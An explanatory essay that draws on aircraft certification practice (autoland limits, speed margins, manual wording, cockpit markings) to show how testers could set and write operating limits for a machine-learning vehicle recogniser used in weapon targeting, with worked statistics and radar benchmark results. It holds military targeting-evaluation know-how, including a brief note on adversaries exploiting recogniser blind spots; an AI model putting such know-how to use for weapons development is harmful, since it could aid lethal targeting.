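| 0 knots | 0 feet | 1 in 26 million |
| 10 knots | 6 feet | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 20 knots | 12 feet | 1 in 117,000 |
| 25 knots | 15 feet | 1 in 32,000 |

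The probability reaches one in 100,000 at just under 21 knots, so the manufacturer could publish a crosswind limit of 20 knots for automatic landing. Above that point, bad landings become more frequent than regulators have decided to accept, although nearly every landing at 25 knots would still be safe.

Such results are sensitive to small errors. If the true standard deviation were 12 feet, the chance of passing the mark in a 20-knot crosswind would be about 1 in 5,900, roughly 20 times higher. From fifty real landings, engineers could estimate the standard deviation only to within about 20%, so they could easily miss the difference. They would also learn almost nothing about whether the scatter still follows a bell curve at four or five standard deviations. Their confidence in the estimates for those rare landings comes mostly from their confidence in the simulator.

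Visibility limits depend on who finishes the landing if part of the system fails, because fog blocks the pilot's view but doesn't bend the radio beams. Some autopilots disconnect after a failure without pushing the aircraft off its path. The pilot then has to land or climb away, and needs some visibility to do so. Other autopilots have enough duplicate channels to complete the landing after a single failure, so regulators can approve them for thicker fog.

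Automatic landing is the closest case in aviation to a targeting model, because regulators first decide how often a bad result is acceptable and testers then look for the conditions in which the system stays within that rate. The average rate depends on how often each condition occurs, as it did for the vehicles on bare ground and in snow, so a simulation with too few strong winds would make the autopilot look better than it is. Someone testing a targeting model could likewise set an acceptable rate of false reports and look for the range at which the software exceeds it. But landing engineers have an advantage, because they can calculate an aircraft's path from equations of motion checked against real flights for decades.

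### Weight and centre of gravity

An aircraft has several maximum weights because different things can go wrong at each stage of a flight. For one group of A320 models, EASA's data sheet gives 77,000 kg for take-off and 66,000 kg for landing. The landing gear is one reason for the difference. US rules require the structure to withstand a touchdown at 10 feet per second at the design landing weight, but only 6 feet per second at the design take-off weight, since a crew would rarely have to land at that weight. The same models also have a minimum weight of 37,230 kg.

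The centre of gravity has a forward and an aft limit. If it is too far forward, the tail can't raise the nose for take-off or landing. If it is too far aft, the aircraft becomes unstable, so a small disturbance in pitch grows. The limits usually change with weight, so the manual shows them as an outline on a chart. Test pilots concentrate on the corners of this outline, such as a heavy aircraft with its centre of gravity at the forward limit.

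Passengers move around during flight and loaders estimate weights imperfectly, so an airline may use weight and balance limits slightly narrower than those the manufacturer proved. In its circular, the FAA asks manufacturers to identify any such reductions already included in the published limits. Otherwise, an airline might subtract the same margin twice, or wrongly assume that the manufacturer had already subtracted it.

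### Why a few test points are enough

Test pilots fly only a tiny share of the combinations of speed, weight, altitude and loading that an aircraft will meet in service. This is enough because engineers know roughly what happens between the tested combinations. The forces on a wing change smoothly with speed, so a calculation that matches the measurements at 300 and 340 knots will not be badly wrong at 320. When the measurements depart from the calculation, the engineers have a warning that they have misunderstood something, and they can stop to find out what.

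Engineers can also use physics to find the worst case without testing every combination of conditions. The distance an aircraft needs to land grows with its weight, the height and temperature of the airfield, the tailwind, and any downhill slope. It is therefore longest when all of these are at their maximum, which is a single corner of the permitted region. If engineers knew only that each condition had its worst value at one end of its range or the other, they would have to check every corner. With ten conditions, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, corners, compared with about a million combinations if each condition is tested at four levels.

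The worst case can fall between the extremes. A wing with half-full fuel tanks may flutter at a lower speed than one with full or empty tanks, because the fuel changes how the wing bends and twists. Engineers therefore calculate the flutter speed for many fuel loads and give the worst ones the most attention. Their theory must be good enough to identify dangerous intermediate loads, since a few flights at the extremes wouldn't reveal them.

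The reasoning also fails if nobody has thought of the most dangerous case. In November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300 crashed in New York after its first officer rapidly pushed the left and right rudder pedals in turn and the tail fin broke off. All 260 people on board and five people on the ground died. The aircraft was below its manoeuvring speed, and many pilots believed that no control input could break an aircraft below that speed. But the design rules covered a single full push on the pedals, and several pushes in alternating directions produced much larger loads. In its circular, the FAA now asks manufacturers to state in the manual that rapid, large, alternating inputs "may result in structural failures at any speed".

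The gap between VMO and VD also leaves room for ordinary mistakes. An A320 crew that drifts 10 knots over the limit has used about a third of the 31 knots available, and the structure is still within its tested range. A demonstrated crosswind has no such allowance, because it is the wind the test pilots flew in. An airline captain who goes 10 knots beyond it is in a wind that nobody has tested, and may have had less practice than the test pilots.

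Crews don't always know that the speed margin is there. *Safety recommendation no. 524* (2017), from the Swiss accident investigation board (STSB), describes an Airbus A319 that accelerated to VMO in a descent. The pilot pulled back so sharply that the load reached 2.33 g, which threw three of the four cabin crew to the floor and seriously injured one. Safety First found that crews had disconnected the autopilot in 25% of a set of flights that exceeded the maximum speed, and Airbus had reports of several abrupt manual recoveries that took the aircraft well off its altitude. Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB) described the follow-up to a Boeing 737 overspeed accident, which included adding an explanation to the manuals that test pilots had flown the type faster than VMO.

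## How test results could become a limit for a targeting model

### Setting the error requirement

As with automatic landing, the people responsible for the weapon have to set an error requirement, the highest error rate they will accept, before testers can limit a targeting model's range, viewing angle or surroundings. One requirement might cap the share of non-targets, such as buses and farm lorries, that the software declares to be targets. Another would cap the share of real targets it misses, because software could meet the first requirement by never declaring a target.

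Without a requirement, testers can show that errors become more common with distance, but not where an operator should stop relying on the software. If they set the requirement after seeing the results, they can choose one that the software already meets.

The acceptable error rate depends on how the weapon will be used. Suppose a sensor passes over 500 civilian vehicles and 10 tanks in a day. Software that mistakes 3% of the civilian vehicles for tanks and finds nine of the real tanks will produce 24 reports, 15 of them false. An army might accept that if an analyst checks every report against other evidence, but would be unlikely to if a weapon acts on the reports directly. The same 3% rate might produce almost no false reports along a stretch of front that civilians have left.

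Engineers who want to put machine learning into civil aircraft work in the same order. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) begins with the hazard analysis that aviation already uses. Engineers list the ways each function can fail, judge how serious each failure would be, and derive the highest acceptable probability of failure. They then test the model against that probability.

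### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Testers run a vehicle recogniser on 300 non-targets at each of four distances, over bare ground, and count how many it classifies as targets. They have agreed beforehand that the true rate of these errors must not exceed 3%.

| Distance | Errors in 300 trials | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Meets 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | Yes |
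| 2 km | 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | Yes |
| 3 km | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | Yes |
| 4 km | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% | No |

The testers compare the requirement with the upper bound because the measured rate may owe something to luck. A recogniser that makes no errors in 300 trials may still make one in the next 300. For *x* errors in *n* trials, the upper bound is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed from *k* = 0 to *x*

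where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. The left side is the chance of seeing *x* errors or fewer if the true error rate is *p*. At 1 km there were no errors, so the equation shrinks to the one for automatic landings, (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 0.99%.

The bound is below 3% at 3 km and above 3% at 4 km, so the results support a limit of 3 km. A fourth error at 3 km would have raised the bound to 3.03% and cut the limit to 2 km. The limit is also sensitive to the requirement. The same results would give a limit of 2 km for a requirement of 2% and 4 km for a requirement of 7%.

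The recogniser may well meet the requirement a little beyond 3 km. A straight line between the last two bounds crosses 3% at about 3.1 km, but nobody has tested the software at that distance. Testers who want the extra distance can run another 300 trials at, say, 3.2 km.

The testers also need to leave a margin, as aircraft manufacturers do with speed limits. If the range on the operator's display can read up to 200 metres too short, a vehicle that appears to be 3,000 metres away may really be at 3,200. To keep the true range within 3,000 metres, the testers subtract 200 metres and set the limit at a displayed range of 2,800 metres. This margin covers only errors in measuring range, and a dirty lens would need a separate allowance.

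All four bounds assume 300 separate trials. If the testers filmed 30 buses and used ten frames of each, the software would tend to get all ten frames of a bus right or all ten wrong. At worst, they would have only 30 trials, and no errors in 30 trials gives an upper bound of 9.5%. The choice of non-targets also matters, because testing the software on 300 family cars provides little evidence about how it would classify fuel tankers.

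### Why a range limit isn't enough

The testers repeat the trials at 1 km with snow on the ground, and the recogniser makes 24 errors in 300. The measured rate is 8% and the upper bound is 11.1%, so the recogniser does worse at 1 km in snow than at 4 km over bare ground. An operator in snow could stay well within 2,800 metres and still get far more false reports than the requirement allows.

The testers need a limit that specifies both ground cover and range, such as "Use only over bare ground, at displayed ranges up to 2,800 metres". Shortening the range limit alone would help only if the recogniser does much better at very short distances, and the shorter limit would then rule out nearly all the useful range over bare ground. If the testers later find that the recogniser works over snow out to 800 metres, they can add a separate range for snow. Aircraft manuals similarly give different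 centre-of-gravity limits for different weights.

The effect of snow was easy to detect because snow raised the error rate by itself. Testers also have to try conditions in combination, because some might raise the error rate only together. For example, low sun might have little effect on the error rate on bare ground but cast long, sharp shadows on snow that the software misclassifies as gun barrels.

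### The cost of testing combinations

Suppose the testers pick five conditions (range, depression angle, ground cover, light and concealment) and four levels of each. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If the requirement is an error rate of at most 1%, shown with 95% confidence, the number of error-free trials *n* for each combination must satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* = 299

The full programme would then take 1,024 × 299 = 306,176 trials. At one trial a minute for eight hours a day, it would last 638 days, assuming snow was available whenever a trial needed it. A requirement of 3% would need only 99 error-free trials per combination, but that is still 101,376 in total. The results would also apply only to the version of the software tested, so retraining it would mean repeating the tests.

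Testers of ordinary software can avoid trying every combination of conditions by using pairwise testing. They choose a set of combinations in which each level of each condition appears at least once with each level of every other condition. Five conditions form ten pairs, and each pair of conditions has 16 pairs of levels, so the set must cover 160 pairs of levels. Each combination covers ten of them, and 16 well-chosen combinations cover all 160. This reduces the programme to 16 × 299 = 4,784 trials.

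This leaves 1,008 combinations untested. The 16 chosen ones include every pair of levels but only a quarter of the groups of three (160 out of 640). Each pair appears just once, with a single setting of the other three conditions. If snow and low sun appear together only at 1 km, with the vehicle in the open, the testers learn nothing about snow and low sun at 3 km. And if the software fails in one of the 16 combinations, they can't tell from that result which of its ten pairs caused the failure.

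Requiring error-free trials is also a harsh standard. A recogniser with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the requirement allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Its chance of doing so in all 16 combinations is practically zero. Testers can avoid rejecting good software by running more trials and allowing a few errors. One error in 473 trials supports the same 1% bound, and so do two errors in 628.

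### Measured results under changed conditions

Researchers can measure how much a recogniser's accuracy depends on conditions, and they have done much of this work with synthetic aperture radar. The radar builds up an image from echoes collected as the aircraft carrying it flies past, and it works by day or night and through cloud.

Most of the early studies used MSTAR, the American collection of radar images from the 1990s. Researchers built more than 50 tests from it, covering both standard and extended conditions. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern recognisers name the vehicle correctly nearly 99% of the time in the standard test, and that many have also reached their peak in the common tests that change the angle or the version of the vehicle.

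These scores probably overstate the software's ability. Most of MSTAR's public images come from one grassy location, so a recogniser can use the ground around a vehicle, as well as the vehicle itself, to identify it. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of methods tried on MSTAR, lists this overlap between training and test backgrounds as a major deficiency. Another is that researchers know all the test images in advance and can tune their methods to them. Some of the concealment tests are also artificial because researchers blanked out part of the image, which leaves out the echoes a real tree would add.

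Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built a larger collection to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle, at four depression angles and in five kinds of surroundings. They trained ten recognisers and measured how often each named the right type, first under the same conditions as in training and then with one condition changed. The table compares the results of SARATR-X, the team's own recogniser and the most accurate under unchanged conditions, with the best result from any of the ten.

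| Condition changed | Trained on | Tested on | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random 70% of images | Remaining 30% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency | X band | Ku band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarization (orientation of the radio waves) | One type | Three others | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Side of vehicle facing the radar | 0–60° | 60–360° | 26.4% | 29.0% |
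| Surroundings | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 19.5% | 33.6% |

Someone guessing at random among 40 types would be right 2.5% of the time. In woodland, SARATR-X was right 2.7% of the time.

Smaller training sets could explain part of the decline, since the recognisers trained on about 68,000 images for the unchanged test and 18,000 to 28,000 for the others. But they can't explain most of it, because the polarization and depression angle tests used the same number of training images, and SARATR-X scored 84.6% on the first and 39.9% on the second.

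SARATR-X's accuracy fell steadily as the depression angle rose above the 15 degrees used in training, to 58.1% at 30 degrees, 41.2% at 45 and 20.5% at 60. Testers could find a sensible cut-off from results like these. A limit on which side of the vehicle faces the radar is harder to set, because accuracy can rise and fall as that angle changes. ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, was trained on angles from 0 to 60 degrees, and its accuracy in the next five 60-degree sectors was 18.0%, 8.3%, 16.4%, 7.4% and 25.5%. One likely reason for this uneven pattern is that opposite sides of a vehicle look alike on radar. Testers who tried only every other sector could have missed the two worst.

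Limits found for one recogniser may not apply to another. HDANet scored highest in changed surroundings, at 33.6%, but scored only 63.1% when the polarization changed, over 20 points below SARATR-X. An army that replaced one with the other would need to find the limits again.

The classification test measures whether software names the right type of vehicle, so these figures can't serve as error rates for false reports. The test counts confusing two models of van as an error, although that might not matter to a weapon's crew, and it doesn't separately measure how often software identifies a harmless vehicle as military. The results also come from radar, whose sharpness doesn't fall with distance as a camera's does, so range might matter more for a camera-based recogniser. The changed-condition tests are deliberately severe, and a developer who could collect training images in all the conditions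 would get closer to the 96.4% in the first row.

Even that 96.4% applies only under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues made most of their flights between eight in the evening and two in the morning, in light wind and without rain or snow, so their results offer little support for using a recogniser in heavy rain. Other researchers have nonetheless used the collection as a harder test than MSTAR. *SAR-GTR* (2025), which proposes another recognition method, uses it on the grounds that MSTAR is too small and its conditions too ideal.

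The project also gives a rough idea of how much work such testing takes. Eight people spent six months collecting the data, 14 labellers and two inspectors then worked for about four months, and the whole effort took nearly two years. The collection has 194,324 images, but most views appear in two formats and four polarizations, so there are only about 24,000 separate views. The full test programme in the previous example needed 306,176 trials.

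### A helicopter that passed one test and failed another

A flight clearance is a military authority's written permission, based on test results, to fly a stated configuration within stated limits. US naval aviation normally gives one on the assumption that a qualified pilot or operator will be in charge. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu asked whether software that chooses a helicopter's landing spot could qualify for a clearance through the same flight tests. Costello and Xu were at the University of Maryland, and Jewell was a test pilot at Aurora Flight Sciences, which developed the software.

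The software, called TALOS, used a laser scanner to find a clear, level spot, then landed a modified UH-1 helicopter on it. Engineers had programmed its rules by hand, so it was not a learned model. The researchers evaluated 21 flights that Aurora had already made for demonstrations and a Marine exercise as if they had been official tests. The Navy did not hold a formal trial.

Six of the flights, at a base in Virginia, stood in for developmental testing, in which test pilots check whether a system meets its contract. The crew placed transport cases on the ground as obstacles and drove a golf cart into the landing area during approaches to see whether the software would abort. The researchers required at least 25 landings without a safety problem, and TALOS made 33, so it would have passed.

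The other 15 flights took place at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the Californian desert, where Marines chose the landing areas. These flights stood in for operational testing, which examines whether a system can do its job in realistic conditions. TALOS made 46 landings and coped well with blowing dust, including one landing in which the pilot could not see the ground. It had more trouble with plants, because its rules treated anything 11 inches high as an obstacle and nobody had cleared the desert shrubs. On one flight it found a valid spot in only two of four areas, although the safety pilot thought he could land in the other two. On another, it avoided the sandbags that Marines had laid out to mark where it should land, treating them as obstacles. When Marines in the field needed water, the safety pilot had to take over and land by hand.

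Costello and colleagues showed the results to senior officers who approve helicopter pilots for command. The officers all agreed that TALOS was not ready to make a pilot's decisions, and the researchers concluded that the Navy would not clear it. TALOS had stayed within its limits and none of its choices would have been unsafe, but the limits were so cautious that it couldn't always do the job. For example, the contract allowed a slope of less than 3 degrees, when the helicopter could handle 6. Adding a generous margin to every limit on a targeting model could have the same result, and crews who find the software useless within its limits will be tempted to use it outside them.

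The 25-landing threshold was also too low to show that the risk was small. If all 25 landings are safe, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe landings is 11.3%. For 33 landings, the number TALOS made, it is still 8.7%. The researchers chose 25 as a nominal figure, and their conclusions depend more on expert judgment than on statistics. A targeting model would need far more trials, although each would cost much less than a helicopter landing.

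### What civil aviation asks of learned components

Aviation authorities normally want developers to trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. Developers can't do this with a learned model, because no single number among its millions corresponds to a requirement. EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which shifts much of the evidence from the code to the data, the training process and the measured performance of the finished model.

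Durand and colleagues describe how a developer might provide that evidence. The developer defines the operational design domain and estimates how often each condition in it will occur. A separate quality team keeps a set of test data that the developers never see. This set covers the full range of those conditions and includes rare cases, weighted by how often they should occur. The developer records every change to the data and labels. After moving the finished model to the aircraft's computer, the developer tests it again, because the conversion can slightly change its results.

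The last step applies directly to weapons. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small processor, so a range limit derived from the laboratory version may be wrong for the compressed version on the drone.

In autumn 2026 the rules for this were still incomplete. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, gives guidance for Level 1, software that assists people, and Level 2, software that decides or acts under human oversight. A third issue, released as a proposal for comment, adds further techniques and extends the guidance to Level 3, where people may have little or no part in real time. Software that marks vehicles on an analyst's screen would resemble Level 1, and a weapon that picks its own targets while a person watches would resemble Level 2.

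EASA has also begun to write rules. Its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, contains what it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and was open for comment for three months, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A second proposal was to follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Bailey (2025) in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, in September 2026, EASA had not yet published the second proposal or its responses to comments on the first.

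Industry is writing a technical standard in parallel. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, calls it ED-324. A first ballot brought in about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later presentation to the FAA, gave a target of June 2026. The two organizations missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible group's web page, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

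The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples, stop learning before they enter service, and perform functions graded no higher than assurance level C. A targeting model of the kind described here would meet the first two conditions but probably not the third. Aviation grades functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Level C is for failures that are serious but shouldn't normally kill anyone. If a false report could lead to an attack on a bus, the function would belong at a higher level, unless something outside the model reliably caught the mistake. Weapons designers can use the draft's methods, but they can't cite it as evidence that civil aviation would accept a learned model in such a role.

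SAE International and EUROCAE state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The worked example takes a similar approach.

### Failures between the tested points

The recogniser in the worked example passed at 2 km and 3 km, and the limit allows its use at 2.5 km, where nobody tested it. With an aircraft, engineers could use physics to predict what happens between the tested points, but the recogniser might do badly at 2.5 km because few of its training images came from that distance. A slight change in the input can also cause a large change in the output, which Durand and colleagues call local instability and describe as a major way for learned models to fail.

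Testers can place their points closer together, but on a grid the number of trials soon becomes impractical. Adding one level between each neighbouring pair turns four levels into seven, and five conditions then make 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations. At 299 trials each, that is about five million trials, and there are still untested gaps between the points.

Random sampling needs far fewer trials than testing on a grid. Testers draw each trial's conditions at random from everything the limits allow, in the proportions they expect in use. If the software makes no errors in 299 such trials, they can be 95% confident that its average error rate across the permitted region is below 1%. This works for any number of conditions and doesn't require performance to change smoothly between points.

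But the average can hide a small region where the software always fails. If that region makes up one part in 1,024 of the whole, it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the average, and 299 random trials have a 75% chance of missing it. This may be tolerable in civil aviation, where bad weather exposes an autopilot's weak points only by chance, but an enemy might look for a targeting model's weak points. A crew that learned which netting made the software mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher could use it deliberately and make a rare failure common.

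Testers can also look for such regions on purpose. Durand and colleagues' method tests a few points, fits a simple approximation of where the model fails, and uses it to choose the next points. It finds failures with far fewer trials than blind sampling, and they demonstrate it on a vision system for landing aircraft. The method needs a simulator that can produce any condition, and somebody must check that simulator against real flights. It also assumes that results at one point help predict results at nearby points, so it could miss a small, isolated failure.

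Testers using any of these plans would also benefit from checking the gaps between tested points directly. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, simulated 729 combinations of six sensor errors to measure the error in an aircraft's estimate of another object's position. He fitted equations to the results, then compared their predictions with 25 new runs at randomly chosen values. Testers of a recogniser could do the same, and if the predictions matched poorly, they would have reason not to trust the limit between its tested points. Even if the predictions matched well at 25 points, the recogniser could still fail in small regions that those points missed.

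Formal verification could remove the gaps altogether, by having a program prove mathematically that a model's output stays the same for every input within a defined range, or find an input for which it doesn't. Researchers have applied it with some success to the networks in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In 2023, however, Durand and colleagues judged formal verifiers too slow for the larger models that aircraft would need, and limited to small networks of simple design. Most methods also dealt with noise in individual pixels but not with changes in brightness or scale. A drafter would want a proof that the software works "in snow up to 800 metres", but no one has a mathematical description of every image that fits those words. Even a successful proof may show only that the label stays the same for images close to a given one, and that label could be wrong for all of them.

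Narrowing the limits is less ambitious but more practical. If the testers fix three of the five conditions, allowing only bare ground, daylight and vehicles in the open, four ranges and four depression angles remain. Testing all 16 combinations in full takes 4,784 trials, the same number as the pairwise plan. Values between neighbouring ranges and angles on the grid remain untested, but random trials there can provide a further check. The army can use the software in fewer situations, and to add snow it will have to pay for another 4,784 trials and wait until winter to run them.

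## Writing the limits and putting them in front of the crew

The testers could justify using the hypothetical vehicle recogniser over bare ground at displayed ranges up to 2,800 metres. An operator still has to find that figure, understand that it is a mandatory limit, and remember it while searching a hillside for tanks. Aviation regulators have established rules for wording such limits, and aircraft designers have several ways to keep them in the pilot's view.

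### How regulators word a limitation

American and European drafting rules are similar, partly because the FAA's *Revisions to Requirements Concerning Airplane Operating Limitations* (2001) removed differences between them. Both call for mandatory wording. Every approved page also has its own notation, so a pilot can tell whether a loose page was approved.

The manual's pages must also match the aircraft. The FAA lets one manual cover several models if it identifies which limits apply to which model or serial number, and a log lists the pages for each. A mark in the margin, such as a vertical bar, shows which lines a revision changed. If another company later modifies the aircraft, it usually writes a supplement, which has its own name on the pages and can override the original manual. A contractor that retrained a targeting model for a new camera could also write a supplement, but it would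 have to name the retrained version, or crews might apply the old limits to the new software.

A manufacturer may list several limits for one quantity, such as a maximum take-off weight for structural strength and another for noise, but only if the limitations section makes clear that the most restrictive one applies. EASA also requires metric units except for airspeed, altitude, vertical speed and navigational distance, where pilots use knots, feet and nautical miles.

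### The FAA's draft revision

The FAA's draft revision of its circular, AC 25.1581-1A, gives stricter advice on wording. Limitations should be explicit, in the active voice, and preferably use words such as "must" and "prohibited". Other sections should avoid those words so that pilots don't mistake a recommendation for a limit. Each limitation should require the crew or the airline to do something, and none should merely describe a system's "shortcomings".

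By these standards, "The recogniser performs poorly in snow" is a bad entry, because it describes a shortcoming and leaves the operator to decide what to do. "The operator must use the recogniser only over bare soil" is better, because it is an order.

The draft would also no longer allow unapproved pages to go unmarked. Some manufacturers had objected that "NOT FAA APPROVED" looks bad next to older manuals with no such label. The FAA would let them propose another phrase but not omit the label, because a reader might assume that the approved cover sheet applies to the whole document. Limitations that came from a special condition or a directive would include a note of their origin, so that a later editor doesn't delete them by mistake.

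The existing circular asks manufacturers to print, next to the maximum operating speed, a statement that crews may not deliberately exceed it. The draft leaves this out, which looks odd because the regulation itself would still require manufacturers to print the statement.

FAA listings still showed the old circular as active in late July 2026. The draft revision is undated and does not appear in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, whose comment deadlines run into December 2026. Until the FAA issues the revision, someone writing limits can borrow the draft's advice but shouldn't cite it as current guidance.

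### From the page to the cockpit

The A320 has a maximum operating speed of 350 knots and a Mach limit that corresponds to a lower airspeed as the aircraft climbs. Above about 25,000 feet the Mach limit is the lower of the two, and at 35,000 feet it is about 280 knots on the airspeed indicator. A red line painted at 350 knots would therefore be wrong for much of the flight.

An airliner's maximum airspeed changes with altitude, so older airliners show it with a moving red-and-white striped needle on the airspeed dial, which pilots call the barber pole. The pilot only has to keep the speed needle below it. Modern displays show airspeed on a vertical scale, with a red-and-black strip covering the speeds above the limit. The A320's computer also moves the strip down when the crew extends the flaps or landing gear, which have lower speed limits of their own, so pilots don't need to work out which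 limit applies.

If the pilot misses the strip and flies too fast, a warning sounds. Section 25.1303 of the US regulations requires a distinctive aural warning whenever the speed exceeds the limit by 6 knots or Mach 0.01. Manufacturing tolerances have to fit inside that allowance. Airbus sets the A320's warning slightly earlier, at 4 knots or Mach 0.006 above the limit. The allowance prevents false alarms from small fluctuations, but it also means a crew can exceed the limit without hearing a warning, as an A320 crew would at 353 knots.

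Engine instruments have a red line at each limit, a green arc for normal operation and a yellow arc for take-off and precautionary ranges. Other limits appear on placards, small fixed signs such as the one showing the maximum speed for each flap setting. US law requires crews to follow the markings and placards as well as the manual.

A physical barrier can reinforce a placard. Suppose an aircraft can land safely with its flaps fully extended but is then too loud to meet its noise standard. The FAA circular recommends a line in the limitations section, a placard, and a physical barrier, such as a crushable guard over that part of the flap lever's track. The guard stops a pilot from selecting full flaps out of habit, but the pilot can break through it in an emergency, because emergency procedures may still use that setting.

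The recogniser could have equivalents of all these. Its designers could draw a red band on the range scale above 2,800 metres and move it for a lens with a different limit. They could also make the operator lift a cover before using the software in a restricted mode. None of this would help with ground cover unless the system could measure it or the operator entered it.

### What pilots learn by heart

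Pilots study an aircraft's limitations when they train for its type rating, the licence endorsement that allows them to fly it, and examiners test them on those limitations. They need to memorise only some of the limits. Boeing's operating manual for the 737 marks certain limits as memory items because a crew could not look them up in time. Its example is the maximum tailwind for take-off and landing, which a pilot may need seconds after the tower reports a change in the wind. The manual's limitations chapter largely omits limits that already appear on a placard or display.

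A useful rule is for a weapon's crew to memorise limits that no instrument shows and that depend on conditions that change during a mission. An operator would have to know the permitted ground cover by heart, because no instrument shows it and the ground changes as the drone moves. The software version can stay on a checklist, since it won't change during a mission.

In training, crews also learn what a limit is for, which a one-line entry can't explain. If the pilot of the Swiss A319 had known about the margin above the speed limit, the recovery might have been gentler.

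### Military manuals

US Navy crews use NATOPS manuals, named after the Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization programme. Many of them, including those for the F/A-18 fighter and the T-6B trainer, list the operating limitations in chapter 4. US Air Force flight manuals traditionally put them in section V. Both services' manuals cover much the same subjects as a civil manual, including engine limits, airspeeds, weights, load factors and prohibited manoeuvres.

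The Navy defines its verbs at the front of each manual. "Shall" makes a procedure mandatory, "should" recommends it, and "may" leaves it optional. "Will" refers only to the future, never to a duty. This prevents arguments about sentences such as "the operator will check the range", which could otherwise be read as an order or a prediction.

Bombs and fuel tanks under the wings change an aircraft's drag, balance and flutter speed, so its limits depend on what it carries. The Air Force puts the F-16's limits for these external stores in a supplementary manual because there are too many combinations for the main one. A targeting model could also need a supplement if one version ran on several drones with different cameras. Crews would then have to consult two documents, and each would have to refer to the other.

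The military has stricter memorisation requirements than most airlines. Air Force student pilots regularly write out their trainer's operating limits and critical emergency steps from memory. But Navy manuals say that they are no substitute for sound judgment, and that a crew may need to modify a procedure in a compound emergency. The drafter of a weapon's limits would need to decide whether operators have similar freedom, and put the decision in writing before anyone needs it.

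### A specimen page

The page below is invented. Its upper range limit and ground cover come from the earlier trials, and everything else is new. The heading would read "Vehicle Recogniser VR-1, Limitations. Document VR1-LIM, page 1 of 1, revision 3. Applies only to software version 4.2.1. Approved", followed by a date and the approving official's signature.

| Subject | Limitation | How the operator would know |
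|---|---|---|
| Software | The operator must confirm that version 4.2.1 is running. | Start-up screen |
| Sensor | Use only with the daylight camera at its narrow lens setting. | Camera menu |
| Range | Use only at displayed ranges from 1,000 to 2,800 metres. | Laser rangefinder readout |
| Viewing angle | Use only with the camera pointing 10 to 30 degrees below the horizontal. | Camera angle readout |
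| Ground cover | Use only where all the ground in view is bare soil, with no snow, standing water or plants. | Looking at the picture |
| Target types | Use only where the mission brief expects no military vehicles except types A, B and C. | Mission brief |
| Prohibited uses | The operator must not attack on the recogniser's report alone, or treat the absence of a report as evidence that an area is clear. | The operator's own intentions |

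Writing the page exposes gaps in the testing. The earlier limit had no minimum range, but the page needs one because the testers never tried the recogniser closer than 1 km. They also tested it only on non-targets, to count false reports, and nobody measured how many tanks it misses. The page therefore forbids the operator to treat a lack of reports as a sign that an area is clear. It also forbids attacking on a report alone, because the 3% error requirement assumes that an analyst checks every report.

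The range entry looks the most precise, yet it has a flaw. Suppose the drone is 486 metres up, with its camera pointing 10 degrees down, so that the ground at the centre of the picture is 2,800 metres away. If the picture covers 2 degrees from top to bottom, the ground at its top edge is at

486 / sin 9° ≈ 3,100 metres

The operator is within the written limit, but the recogniser may be labelling a vehicle farther away than the trials support. The designers could fix this by also calculating and displaying the distance to the top edge.

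Two other lines, on bare soil and target types, depend on people to apply them. For bare soil, photographs of borderline cases, such as a field with a few weeds, would help more than a longer definition. The drafter could also show ten operators 50 pictures and ask which are inside the limit. If the operators often disagreed, the wording would need more work. For target types, the operator can only check what the brief states.

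The FAA wants manufacturers to verify before certification that proposed procedures are technically valid and practical in operation. Testing the limits page with operators would check the same things for a targeting model's limits, and would cost far less than the trials the limits are based on.

### A limit, a demonstrated value or a table

A drafter could present the same range results in three ways, and each leaves something out.

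| Form | Example | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limit | "Use only at displayed ranges up to 2,800 metres." | How quickly errors increase beyond the limit |
| Demonstrated value | "Demonstrated to 3,000 metres over bare ground." | Whether the software fails farther out, and whether the crew may go there |
| Error-rate table | Upper bounds of 1.0%, 1.6%, 2.6% and 6.4% at 1, 2, 3 and 4 km | A decision about which rate is acceptable |

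The binding limit is the easiest to obey and to check afterwards. But it treats 1 km and 2.8 km alike, even though the upper bound on false reports is more than twice as high near the limit. It also gives a commander who is thinking of breaking it no idea of the risk.

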